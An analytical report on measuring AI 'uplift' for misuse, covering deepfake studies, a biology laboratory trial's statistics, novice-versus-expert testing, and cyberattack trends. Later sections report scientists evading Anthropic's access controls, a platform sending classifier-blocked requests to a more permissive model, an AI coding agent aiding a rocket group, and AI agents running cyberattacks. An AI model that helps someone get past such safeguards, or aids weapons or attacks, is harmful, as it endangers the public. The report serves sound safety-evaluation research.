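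For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made deepfakes with industry partners and a professional actor. Viewers found these videos about as credible as misinformation in text or audio. A better fake therefore need not deceive more people, perhaps because much of what makes a false story believable is already in the words. Poor workmanship may not be the reason an amateur's videos didn't reliably beat text.

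Other evidence suggests that doctored pictures can make false claims more convincing. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of earlier research, cites an experiment in which text with doctored photographs was more credible than text alone, and another that found doctored photographs had a small but consistent effect on what people believed about past events. The studies disagree about the size of the effect, which may also depend on what viewers already think of the person pictured.

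### How well people and software spot fakes

*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 200 people with 95 automated detectors on two sets of videos, each half genuine and half fake. One set came from YouTube and mostly showed well-lit faces looking at the camera. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing things like drinking coffee or opening a closet. The researchers then made the fakes by swapping faces with public tools, to imitate what a non-expert might produce.

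The University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* describes another study, published in January 2026, that tested thousands of people on still images and videos.

| Material | People's accuracy | Software's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Still faces (University of Florida) | Chance | Up to 97% |
| Videos of people talking (University of Florida) | About two-thirds | Chance |
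| YouTube videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 74% | 61% |
| Home videos (Postiglione and colleagues) | 78% | 54% |

The software figures in the last two rows are averages, and nobody would choose an average detector if a better one were available. Some detectors did much better than 61% on the YouTube videos, but nearly all were close to guessing on the home videos, so choosing carefully would have helped very little there. Postiglione and colleagues suspect that detectors perform poorly with shaky cameras, poor lighting and faces partly out of view, which are common in phone videos.

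People and software also make different mistakes. People tend to mistake good fakes for genuine videos, while the detectors tended to flag genuine videos as fake. Combining many people's judgements with the software's raised accuracy to 94% on the YouTube videos. On the home videos, people's combined judgements alone reached 93%, and adding the software's made no real difference. A newsroom or a court could assemble a panel like this, but someone scrolling through videos on a phone has only their own judgement.

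Training professionals to spot AI-generated images seems to help only modestly. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts judging real and AI-generated images were 68% to 73% accurate before a training course, depending on how often they used generative AI. The course raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for frequent users. The estimated gains for the others were smaller and could have been due to chance.

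The analysts' false alarms matter at least as much. Those who rarely used generative AI called 40.5% of the real images fake, and daily users called 18.5% of them fake. If one image in 100 were fake, a daily user would raise about 18 false alarms for every fake they saw. In the Irish study, at least three-quarters of people identified the invented story when asked, but a third also rejected a true one. Such suspicion makes it easier to deny real evidence, an effect that *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* calls the "liar's dividend".

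All these tests probably overstate how well viewers detect fakes, because participants were told to look for them. Online, viewers get no such instruction, and they also do much of the distribution. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), which used short clips from three popular video generators, found that overconfidence in recognising AI-made videos was associated with intention to share. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, but if it does, forgers would benefit from viewers who overestimate their ability to spot fakes.

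### Who makes harmful fakes

A fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even when everybody knows it is fake, so its maker doesn't need to convince anyone it is real. The evidence that unskilled people cause harm with forged media is strongest for these images.

Flynn, Powell and colleagues interviewed ten people in Australia who had made and shared sexualized deepfakes (*Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*). One had searched online, found a website and put in a picture. Another called it "quite a simple task" and was surprised and rather frightened by how easy it was. The researchers conclude that the methods required little skill or training. Because the study included only people who had succeeded, it doesn't show how many others tried and gave up. Seven of the ten had also misused real sexual images, so for many of them the software made another kind of abuse possible without creating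 the willingness to commit it.

*Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues of 7,231 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States. Of those surveyed, 3.2% said they had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent. A further 1.4% reported doing so with images altered without AI, so more than twice as many people reported using AI as reported using only other methods. Some of the AI users might have edited a picture by hand if they'd had to, but it seems unlikely that all of them would have. Makers most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off, while 22% said they wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

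That survey asked only about what people had done since turning 18, so it missed acts by minors, who appear often in South Korean police figures. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 411 of the 506 people caught for deepfake sex crimes in the first ten months of 2024 were teenagers, and that 78 were aged 10 to 14. In the following year, police recorded 1,553 cases, and nearly 62% of the suspects were teenagers, according to The Star's *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (2025).

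Arrest figures cover only the people police catch, and a teenager who sends a fake to classmates is easier to trace than an adult who posts anonymously on a foreign website. The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026) reports that foreign platforms answered only 58% of police requests for data. Adults may therefore make up a larger share of offenders than of those arrested, but the arrests still show that children without professional training can make these images.

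Children can also get the software easily. For Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026), investigators using test accounts for a 13-year-old boy found 135 apps in the two companies' stores that could undress people in photographs or put them into sexual videos. Apple and Google both prohibit such apps. When the companies removed some of them, the copies on the test phones kept working.

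### Getting the fake to its audience

Distribution is a small obstacle for someone who wants to humiliate a person they know. The people Flynn and colleagues interviewed mostly used private messages and group chats, and one used groups of up to 50 people. An image seen by only a few dozen people can do severe damage if they are the victim's colleagues or relatives. Removing the image is much harder than sharing it. The Korea Times quotes a South Korean official as saying that overseas sites rarely comply with removal requests. The authorities can ask internet providers to block access within the country, but the original may stay online.

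Fraud requires persuasion, though sometimes of very few people. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* recounts how criminals used AI-generated participants in a video conference in January 2024 to get $25 million in transfers from the engineering company Arup. The criminals still had to choose a believable request and put it to people who could move the money, and a video generator doesn't do either by itself.

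A political forger usually has to reach voters who haven't made up their minds and persuade them, even as journalists and opponents try to discredit the video. Counting political deepfakes is therefore a poor way to estimate how many people they deceive. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* found that most of those in one large database weren't meant to mislead. Many were satire, and others promoted a cause or tried to make a candidate look good.

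### Would skilled editors gain more?

There appears to be no public randomised trial comparing skilled editors making fakes with and without generative software. Mehta and colleagues suggested that future work compare novices' fakes with those of experts who had no time limit.

The closest experiment concerns ordinary images rather than forgeries. In *Expertise elevates AI usage*, Eisenmann, Karjus and Brinkmann (2025) gave professional artists and untrained people the same kind of AI image software and asked them to copy pictures accurately and to produce original variations. The artists did slightly better at both tasks, so skill still helped a little. But because everyone used AI, the experiment doesn't show how much the software added for either group.

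It is therefore unclear whether generative software has narrowed the gap between amateurs and professionals or helped both equally. Editors might gain less because the software does what they could already do, as happened with the experts in the reverse-engineering study. Or they might gain more, because they can see and repair the mistimed lips that spoil an amateur's fake. One student in the first Mehta study altered the lip movements with conventional editing software. This is very slow work, but the most accurate of the detector's four algorithms gave the video a score of 7, where 100 means fake. This single example suggests that manual skill can still help a forger get past software designed to detect generated faces.

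The studies of persuasion don't settle the question either. Neither an amateur's fakes in Ireland nor the professionally made ones in the Barari study clearly outperformed text, but the two studies used different stories and audiences. A direct test would randomly assign both novices and editors to work with or without the software, then mix their videos with genuine ones and show them to people who hadn't been told to look for fakes. The researchers would have to tell viewers afterwards which videos were fake. Murphy and colleagues checked the effect of this kind of debriefing in a follow-up with 300 people and found that the fakes had no lasting effect on their beliefs or memories.

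## How far can the result of an uplift trial be trusted?

When a task is hard enough to resemble real misuse, most beginners fail it with or without AI, so researchers have few successes to compare. In the Active Site laboratory trial, only nine of the 153 novices completed the core sequence, although the success rates assumed in the plan implied about 45. With so few successes, the result depends heavily on chance and on the choice of measure. Other problems, such as control participants using AI, can distort the estimate even in a large trial.

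### The plan for the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial by simulating it with assumed success rates for the three core tasks.

| Task | Control group, assumed | Control group, actual | AI group, assumed | AI group, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
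| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Multiplying the control group's three assumed rates gives 13%, but the plan uses 18.8% because the researchers assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would also tend to succeed at virus production. The expected gap between the groups was 21.6 percentage points, and about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting it. The planned test was one-sided, so it looked only for evidence that AI helped. Such a test needs fewer people, but it can't show that AI made people perform worse.

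When planning the trial, the researchers estimated almost correctly how many people would manage cell culture without AI, but greatly overestimated how many would manage the other two tasks. They also assumed that AI would produce a gain of 27 points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture, but the AI group did slightly worse at cloning and more than 13 points better at cell culture.

Outside forecasters came closer. A group of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to finish. If those forecasts had been right, the trial would still have had roughly a three-quarters chance of detecting the difference. Hong and colleagues say the procedures were harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had indicated, and note that forecasters of social science experiments tend to overestimate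 effects. They suggest larger pilots or longer trials, both of which cost more.

In the companion study, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also considered what a larger result would mean. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so they didn't expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's predictions, though agreement doesn't make those estimates accurate.

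### What the trial could detect

The trial's power calculation uses an odds ratio, which is the AI group's odds of success (successes per failure) divided by the control group's. In the control group, five of 76 people finished (6.6%) and 71 did not, so the odds were about 0.07. With an odds ratio of 2, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, and with an odds ratio of 3, about 17% would have.

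Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the control group's actual success rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. The trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, an odds ratio of about 2.9. Because the tasks were harder than expected, its chance of detecting an effect of that relative size fell to a little over 70%.

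If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, nearly two out of three trials like this one would still have reported no significant difference, so that result doesn't show that AI has no effect. The number of finishers, four with AI and five without, is a little more informative than the significance test. Those counts are a little over twice as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds, and about six times as likely as if it triples them. They are therefore weak evidence against a doubling and fairly good evidence against a tripling. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, a trial would need about 440 people per group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had.

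A harder task doesn't always solve this. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the report on the Los Alamos pilot, recommends a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. This works well if AI enables many people to finish, but if it helps only a few, the trial may still be inconclusive. If nobody in Active Site's control group had finished, four finishers in the AI group would still have given a P value of about 0.06, just short of statistical significance.

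### Counting partial progress

Some practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favour measuring the parts of a long task separately, which yields more data from each participant. But a trial meant to test whether AI enables people to finish the whole task needs intermediate measures that predict finishing.

The milestone for virus production in the Active Site trial was misleading. Ten people in the AI group reached it, yet 14 produced enough virus to succeed, so at least four succeeded without passing what was supposed to be an intermediate point. The milestone and the final test measured different things, and the researchers lowered the final standard after the trial, which may have increased the mismatch. The cloning milestone was misleading in another way, because the AI group was ahead at the milestone and behind at the end.

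*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in May 2026, recommends choosing one main outcome in advance and not searching for new measures after a null result. It allows a combined measure if researchers register and justify its weighting beforehand. By this standard, Active Site's step counts and pooled estimate are exploratory, and the researchers present them that way.

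The pooled estimate also depends on modelling assumptions. Hong and colleagues compared four models and chose the one that best predicted results left out of the fitting. Their estimates differed less for the overall effect than for individual tasks, so the pooled figure is a better guide to whether AI helped overall than to which tasks it helped with.

The chosen model's figure of 1.42 for a typical task relies on an estimate of how much AI's effect varies between tasks. That estimate comes from only five tasks, which the researchers picked deliberately rather than at random. The range around the figure therefore depends partly on what the researchers assumed about this variation before seeing the data, and it may not apply to a task with a very different bottleneck.

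### Description or a tested effect

After running their pilot, the Los Alamos team concluded in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. The team would rather count the mistakes participants make at each stage and watch how they use the AI.

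A detailed record of this kind can help researchers find safeguards. The pilot's volunteers had trouble when the AI gave them false instructions about equipment, so the team suggested that models could refuse to explain how to operate specific laboratory machines. The team also argues that uplift studies don't need to produce an unambiguous answer, because they aren't currently used to make a single yes-or-no decision.

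Developers make a yes-or-no decision when they choose whether a model needs stronger safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that such decisions require evidence of cause and effect, because people who choose to use AI may already be more capable or motivated than those who don't. Trials are still worth running despite variation between people. With random assignment, this variation increases the number of participants a trial needs but doesn't make the comparison unfair.

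The reply seems right about whether an effect exists, while the Los Alamos approach is better at explaining one. Success rates alone made it look as if Active Site's novices had failed at the bench, and only their notebooks showed how many had unworkable plans. The May 2026 guidelines also recommend keeping chat logs, recordings and interviews, so researchers can use both approaches.

Researchers also have to decide how many people to recruit. The Los Alamos team suggests an AI group of about 1 divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the group would need at least 100 people, so that the study could detect a success that occurs in about 1% of attempts. But at that rate, a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of producing even one success, and one success wouldn't show that AI had caused it. The rule also treats 100 people trying once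 like one person trying 100 times, although the persistent person may learn from each failure.

### Which way each problem pushes the estimate

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, writes in an account for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. Some of the individual problems bias the result in a fairly predictable direction.

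| Problem | Likely error in the measured uplift |
|---|---|
| The control group uses AI | Too close to zero |
| The AI group uses AI badly | Too low for a skilled user |
| Safeguards block some answers | Too low for someone who can get around them |
| Better models appear before publication | Too low for current models |
| Participants have weak incentives | Could go either way |
| The trial is short | Could go either way |
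| Participants know they have AI | Could go either way |

**AI in the control group.** When people in the control group use AI, the measured effect shrinks roughly in proportion to how much they use it. The four people in Active Site's control group who admitted using AI did so in at most a quarter of their sessions. Even if all four had used it as freely as the AI group, a true gain of 20 percentage points would have shrunk by only about one point. Others may have used AI without admitting it, but it would take a lot of hidden use to explain the trial's null result.

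Active Site blocked AI sites, lent participants devices and kept the groups in separate rooms. Practitioners cited in Paskov and colleagues suggest an "amnesty" after the trial, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Longer and more realistic studies are harder to protect because participants have more opportunities to use AI or learn from someone who does.

If the control group uses no AI at all, the trial measures what AI adds as a whole, while a developer may want to know what a new model adds to the AI people already have. One practitioner compared measuring against existing AI to boiling a frog, since each new model may add only a little to the previous one even when the total increase is large.

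**Incentives.** An attacker may be much more determined than a paid volunteer. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends pay that reflects participants' skills, possibly with bonuses for reaching milestones. Such rewards can make participants' effort more realistic, but Paskov and colleagues point out that they also give the control group a reason to cheat, which can pull the uplift estimate towards zero. Weak motivation probably lowers success in both groups. Whether it also lowers the measured uplift depends on whether people using a chatbot are more or less likely to give up than people searching websites.

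Participants inevitably know whether they have AI, and having it can make them try harder. Their expectations may therefore affect the result. This effect is an error if the researchers want to measure the quality of the model's advice, but it should be counted if they want to know what people with access to AI will achieve.

**Elicitation.** Researchers interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that participants given AI often use it less than expected, though some rely on it so heavily that they forget to search the internet. Both habits can lower the measured uplift. Training helps, but if only the AI group receives it, they might also learn some biology from it, which would make the AI look more useful than it is. Giving people several models lets them check one against another, which may increase uplift but makes it hard to attribute the result to any one developer's model.

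**Duration.** Suppose AI saves each person a week but doesn't change who can eventually finish. AI would then raise the completion rate in a short trial but make no difference in one that ran a few weeks longer. But if people need months to learn to use AI well, a short trial would underestimate uplift. Active Site's participants became faster at cell culture with AI, so the deadline could have affected its result in either of these ways.

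The models available to the AI group can change during a trial. In Active Site's trial, which ended on August 22, 2025, the AI group received GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the estimate mostly reflects older models. Models can also change without a new name. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that while the team was designing its study, what appeared to be the same model began refusing many more requests. If everyone in the AI group receives a change at the same time, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but it no longer measures the effect of one fixed model.

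A trial also tests only the route to the goal that its designers chose. As another practitioner warned, finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on the others.

Most of the errors with a clear direction in the Active Site trial suggest that it understated what a skilled person could do with current AI. Its estimate still isn't a safe lower limit, because only nine participants finished and chance could have moved the result in either direction.

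### The cost and the delay

Righetti reports in the METR account that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. That is similar to the cost of major biology benchmarks, which Righetti puts at about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But developers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, while a new trial needs new participants. Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run such an operation, a greater obstacle than money.

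The trial cost about $12,400 per participant, but most of the total cost was fixed, so doubling the number of participants should cost much less than twice as much. Righetti adds that once researchers have recruited participants, they can easily give them another model. But if everyone can use every model, the trial can't show how much each one contributed.

Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the trial ended. Righetti therefore proposes perhaps two large trials a year, and more over time, separate from the release schedule. Developers would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show whether the scores still reflect what people can do. If constant evidence became necessary, researchers could run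 a continuous trial, recruiting new people as models came out.

This plan accepts that some models will reach the public before anyone has tested them in a trial. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards later. The safeguards must be ready before the trial finds a problem, since recent ones probably took months to build. The plan doesn't work if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, because they can't be taken back. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

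*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* proposes using trials to build better benchmarks. A group of organisations would run one or more large trials, find out exactly where AI helps people, and turn those moments into video, audio and text tests for later models. Running the tests would be much cheaper than repeating a trial, but they could quickly become outdated. For example, the pilot's red-button error seemed to disappear when the team switched to another version of ChatGPT.

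Practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest other ways to save time. Laboratories could share a library of standard tasks, though researchers might then concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. AI agents could test a task for design flaws before people try it, but they may not make the mistakes that people make. Companies could also release a product to some users before others and let researchers compare the two groups. Researchers would then not need to recruit participants, but they could only study tasks that customers already do.

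### What researchers should disclose

Readers can't judge these problems unless researchers describe their methods. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or wrote detailed plans. The interviewees discussed 16 studies and expected that commercial or security concerns would keep three of them from ever being published.

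The 28 formal criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* apply to benchmarks, but an appendix gives preliminary guidance for uplift studies. It recommends that researchers disclose:

- how they chose the task and the measures of success, and whether they consulted experts
- how they defined a group such as "novices", how they recruited people and what experience those people had
- what the study was, and wasn't, large enough to show
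- how they kept AI away from the control group, and any notable failures
- which models and tools participants had, whether safeguards were on, and what training participants received

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers both benchmarks and uplift studies for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its suggestions are grouped by stage, from design to documentation, and include registering the analysis in advance and reporting how researchers prompted the model and how much computing power they let it use.

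The 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* are the most demanding. Under them, researchers should report exact P values with effect sizes and confidence intervals, explain every departure from the registered plan, disclose support from AI companies, and share their data and code. Researchers who change a measure during the study should report the results under both versions. Active Site, for example, would report its virus production results under the original standard as well as the lower one.

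The guidelines also include a template for stating a result without exaggerating it. For Active Site, it would read roughly: "Among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks over eight weeks, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate by a factor of 0.79 compared with internet access alone (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Applying this to other people, tasks or models requires more evidence." This wording is much harder to misread as "AI doesn't help novices".

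Publishing the full details of a biology task might help someone do harm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Outsiders would have to trust that body's judgement, but they would know that somebody without a stake in the model had seen the evidence.

Nobody has yet shown that following the May 2026 guidelines improves research. Their developers acknowledge this, and also that some teams will struggle to meet all 33. The stricter threshold for statistical significance would be especially expensive. Even assuming the optimistic success rates in Active Site's original plan, the trial would have needed about 130 people per group instead of 75.

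## When does removing a bottleneck change who can cause harm?

Even a perfectly accurate uplift trial estimates only the average effect on its participants. Someone judging how dangerous a model is usually wants to know how many people can now finish a harmful task who couldn't before. These figures can differ greatly because the value of extra help depends on how close a person already was to finishing.

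### An average gain and a count of people

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a task scored out of 100, and anyone who scores at least 80 has finished it. Of these people, 900 are beginners who score 20, 90 have some training and score 75, and ten are experts who score 95. The table compares two imaginary models. Model X adds 40 points to each beginner's score, and Model Y adds five points to the score of each partly trained person.

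| | Beginners (900) | Some training (90) | Experts (10) | Average gain | People who can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 75 | 95 | None | 10 |
| Model X | 60 | 75 | 95 | 36 points | 10 |
| Model Y | 20 | 80 | 95 | 0.45 points | 100 |

Model Y multiplies the number of people who can finish by ten, while Model X adds nobody. In a study of average scores, however, Model X would look alarming and Model Y would look harmless. Model X still matters for the future, because its users are now 20 points short instead of 60. If a later model gave them another 20 points, all 900 would become able to finish at once.

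In Anthropic's written trial of Claude Opus 4, as with Model X, marks were much higher, but every plan still had at least one critical failure. A large gain from a low base can leave someone well short of a successful attack. The NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, allowed for this in a January 2024 forecast. It expected AI to give the least skilled attackers "significant uplift (from low base)" in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up information or access.

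Measuring completion instead of scores removes part of the problem, because the percentage-point difference is the number of extra finishers per hundred people. But that number applies only to people like the participants. The Active Site trial tested only novices, so we can infer little from its result about a biology graduate with a year of laboratory experience.

To estimate how many more people could cause harm with a model's help, researchers need to know how much the model helps at each skill level, how many people are at that level and how far they are from finishing. Few studies report even the first. OpenAI's 2024 planning trial separated experts from students, and Meta's trial, RAND's trial and the reverse-engineering study made similar comparisons in cybersecurity. In those cybersecurity studies, less experienced people generally seemed to gain more. In laboratory biology, no public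 hands-on trial compares skill levels, and none appears to have tested experts.

### Should researchers test novices or experts?

People who favour novice trials point out that novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the roughly 200,000 with a doctorate in biology. The two groups would produce the same number of successful attacks only if each would-be attacker with a doctorate were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as one without. For example, if someone with a doctorate had a 15% chance, a novice would need only a 0.01% chance.

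This calculation assumes that trained people are as likely as anyone else to want to cause harm. It also counts all attacks equally, although an expert's attack would probably do more damage.

There is some evidence that misuse by trained people is rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018) describes a Swiss project with participants from more than 30 academic institutes, only one of whom had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse. Participants also noted that the world had seen only one large incident of research-related misuse, the 2001 mailing of letters containing a biological agent in the United States. But a project of this size could easily miss something as rare as one person in a million.

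Those who want researchers to test experts point to the 2001 anthrax letters, whose sender was probably a senior biodefence researcher. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo also had graduate degrees. People have warned about amateurs for more than twenty years. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) traces the concern to a 2003 article about home laboratories, and lists the idea that amateur biology could equip terrorists as one of its "myths".

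The history is a weak guide to the future, though. If novices haven't carried out such attacks because they lacked the skill, we can't infer that they still wouldn't once AI supplied it.

The stronger argument for testing experts is that a better model should help them before it helps novices, because trained people can make better use of its advice. By the time novices in a trial can finish a dangerous task with AI, people with more training may have been able to do so for months or years. A developer who waited for novices to succeed before adding safeguards would add them too late.

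This argument is strongest for people with partial training. AI might enable a graduate who can do every step except one to complete a project, whereas an experienced virologist who can already complete it may only finish sooner. Trials that recruit only novices or only people with doctorates exclude that graduate.

At the 2022 rate, ten years of American biology graduates would put about 1.3 million people in this middle group. If one person in a million wants to cause mass harm, one or two of these graduates would, compared with 300 people in the whole population. The graduates would still be the greater danger if AI made each of them more than about 230 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That is quite possible when most novices have almost no chance.

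Defenders of novice trials can also question whether experts always benefit first. RAND's retest of its cyber challenges suggests that when an agent does the work, a novice may be able to finish almost as soon as an expert can.

Novices are also easier to study, because people with no experience resemble one another more than experts do. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a laboratory head with twenty years' experience are both experts, but we would expect very different results from them. One proposal is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results. Half of the experts would use AI first. However, it is difficult to find two equally hard tasks, and experts who use AI first may learn something that helps them on the task without it.

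A simpler proposal is to randomly assign about 100 experts to the two groups. With 50 in each group, the trial would have 80% power to detect a rise in the success rate from 30% to about 57%. It could therefore find a large effect but would usually miss a moderate one.

### How the number of steps affects the answer

Sandberg and Nelson's risk-chain model helps explain when each side would be right. They assumed that a few actors have a great deal of power and many have very little. In their model, a biological attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weak ones are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weaker actors quickly become the more likely source.

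Suppose 10,000 novices each have a 10% chance of completing any given step, and ten experts each have a 90% chance. The table shows how many in each group we would expect to finish every step.

| Steps in the task | Novices who finish | Experts who finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

If an AI system took over two of the four steps, it would add 99 novices but only one or two experts to the people who finish, because each step eliminates nine out of ten novices. When people must do all four steps themselves, most of those who finish are experts, so a safety study that ignored experts would miss most of the danger.

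So the choice of participants should depend on what the AI does. For a model that gives advice during a long laboratory project, testing people with partial or full training seems more urgent than testing novices. For an agent that carries out most of a cyberattack, testing novices is at least as important as testing trained people.

The choice also affects safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that the safeguards on the company's earlier models were mostly meant to stop novices from recreating known biological weapons. Several people whose accounts Anthropic later investigated were professional scientists working on something else.

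### Five cases involving scientists

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which working scientists used its Claude models for biological research that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't assert that they intended harm. The scientists had evaded its controls on access from certain countries, and it banned the accounts it linked to the cases.

The amount of help varied widely. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on a dangerous virus. Anthropic's safety classifiers had restricted this work to its weakest models, and the company judged that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central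 hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan.

Another group of researchers reached Claude through a platform built for life scientists. When Anthropic's classifier blocked requests from the platform's users, its developer arranged to send such requests to another company's more permissive model. The last two cases involved computer-aided work on venoms and toxins, which the researchers described largely as work on new medicines. The classifier hardly interfered with either case because it was meant to keep novices from making known weapons.

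These cases look more like existing scientists doing more work than new people gaining the ability to do it. The scientists had training and institutional support, and some had access to specialised laboratories. An application that takes an hour could save its author weeks, but it doesn't supply a laboratory or the skill to use one. The toxin cases are less clear, because a biologist who knew toxins well but couldn't program might have lacked only the skill that Claude provided. Anthropic doesn't report what either researcher could have done without Claude.

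The cases give some support to people who want more focus on experts, since they show trained scientists seeking help with sensitive research while many safeguards were aimed at novices. They don't show that AI has brought any of these scientists closer to a weapon, and Anthropic says they aren't evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

These cases also can't show that novices are a smaller problem, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones rather than a typical sample. It searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considered adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, but a search like that will mainly find scientists. A novice who openly asked for help with a weapon might be blocked at the first message, leaving investigators little to describe.

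Even a full record of someone's messages may not reveal the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. People in such a programme could describe their work honestly to a chatbot without knowing what it was for.

Security specialists still worry more about people who newly gain the ability to cause harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 100 national security experts. Seventy per cent thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They saw lower barriers for less skilled people and states as the main threat. Harvard's Belfer Center likewise describes lower barriers as the most immediate misuse risk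 from combining AI with biology. These are informed opinions about what could happen, and the five cases neither confirm nor contradict them.

The same Anthropic report describes a case outside biology that comes closer to showing AI replacing a missing skill. A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets used Anthropic's coding agent in place of human software engineers. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Good code would have given the group a new capability if software had been all it lacked, so the apparent failure suggests that either the code wasn't good enough or something else was missing. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon.

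### More cyberattacks, but by whom?

The evidence of growing misuse is much stronger in cybersecurity. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC warned on November 24 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining freely available software for running AI agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, learned from failures immediately, and cost little to run at scale.

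According to the NCSC, the agents exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no new capability. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The agents were also easy for defenders to detect, though future versions might be stealthier.

The NCSC said the attack methods were familiar, but people who had never carried out an attack before could have used them. The agency also described more incidents in several sectors. That rise doesn't show whether there were new attackers, because one person with an agent may be able to attack hundreds of organisations, and Martin's account doesn't include a count of the people responsible.

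Existing attackers could also have switched to AI, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total. Three weeks before the warning, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software companies were finding far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. The two reports don't necessarily conflict, because attackers may have switched in this way, or figures for the total may take longer to collect.

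The NCSC had allowed for both kinds of change in its forecasts. In January 2024, it expected AI to lower the barrier for novice criminals, hackers for hire and political activists. In May 2025, it expected that only highly capable states would soon be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Both forecasts could be right, because breaking into a poorly protected company requires much less than a long espionage campaign against a careful government.

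Anthropic makes the stronger claim that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its examples include a political activist, several people seeking money and a state espionage operator. Each attacked many victims in campaigns that the company thinks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In these cases, AI seems to have let one person do the work of a team.

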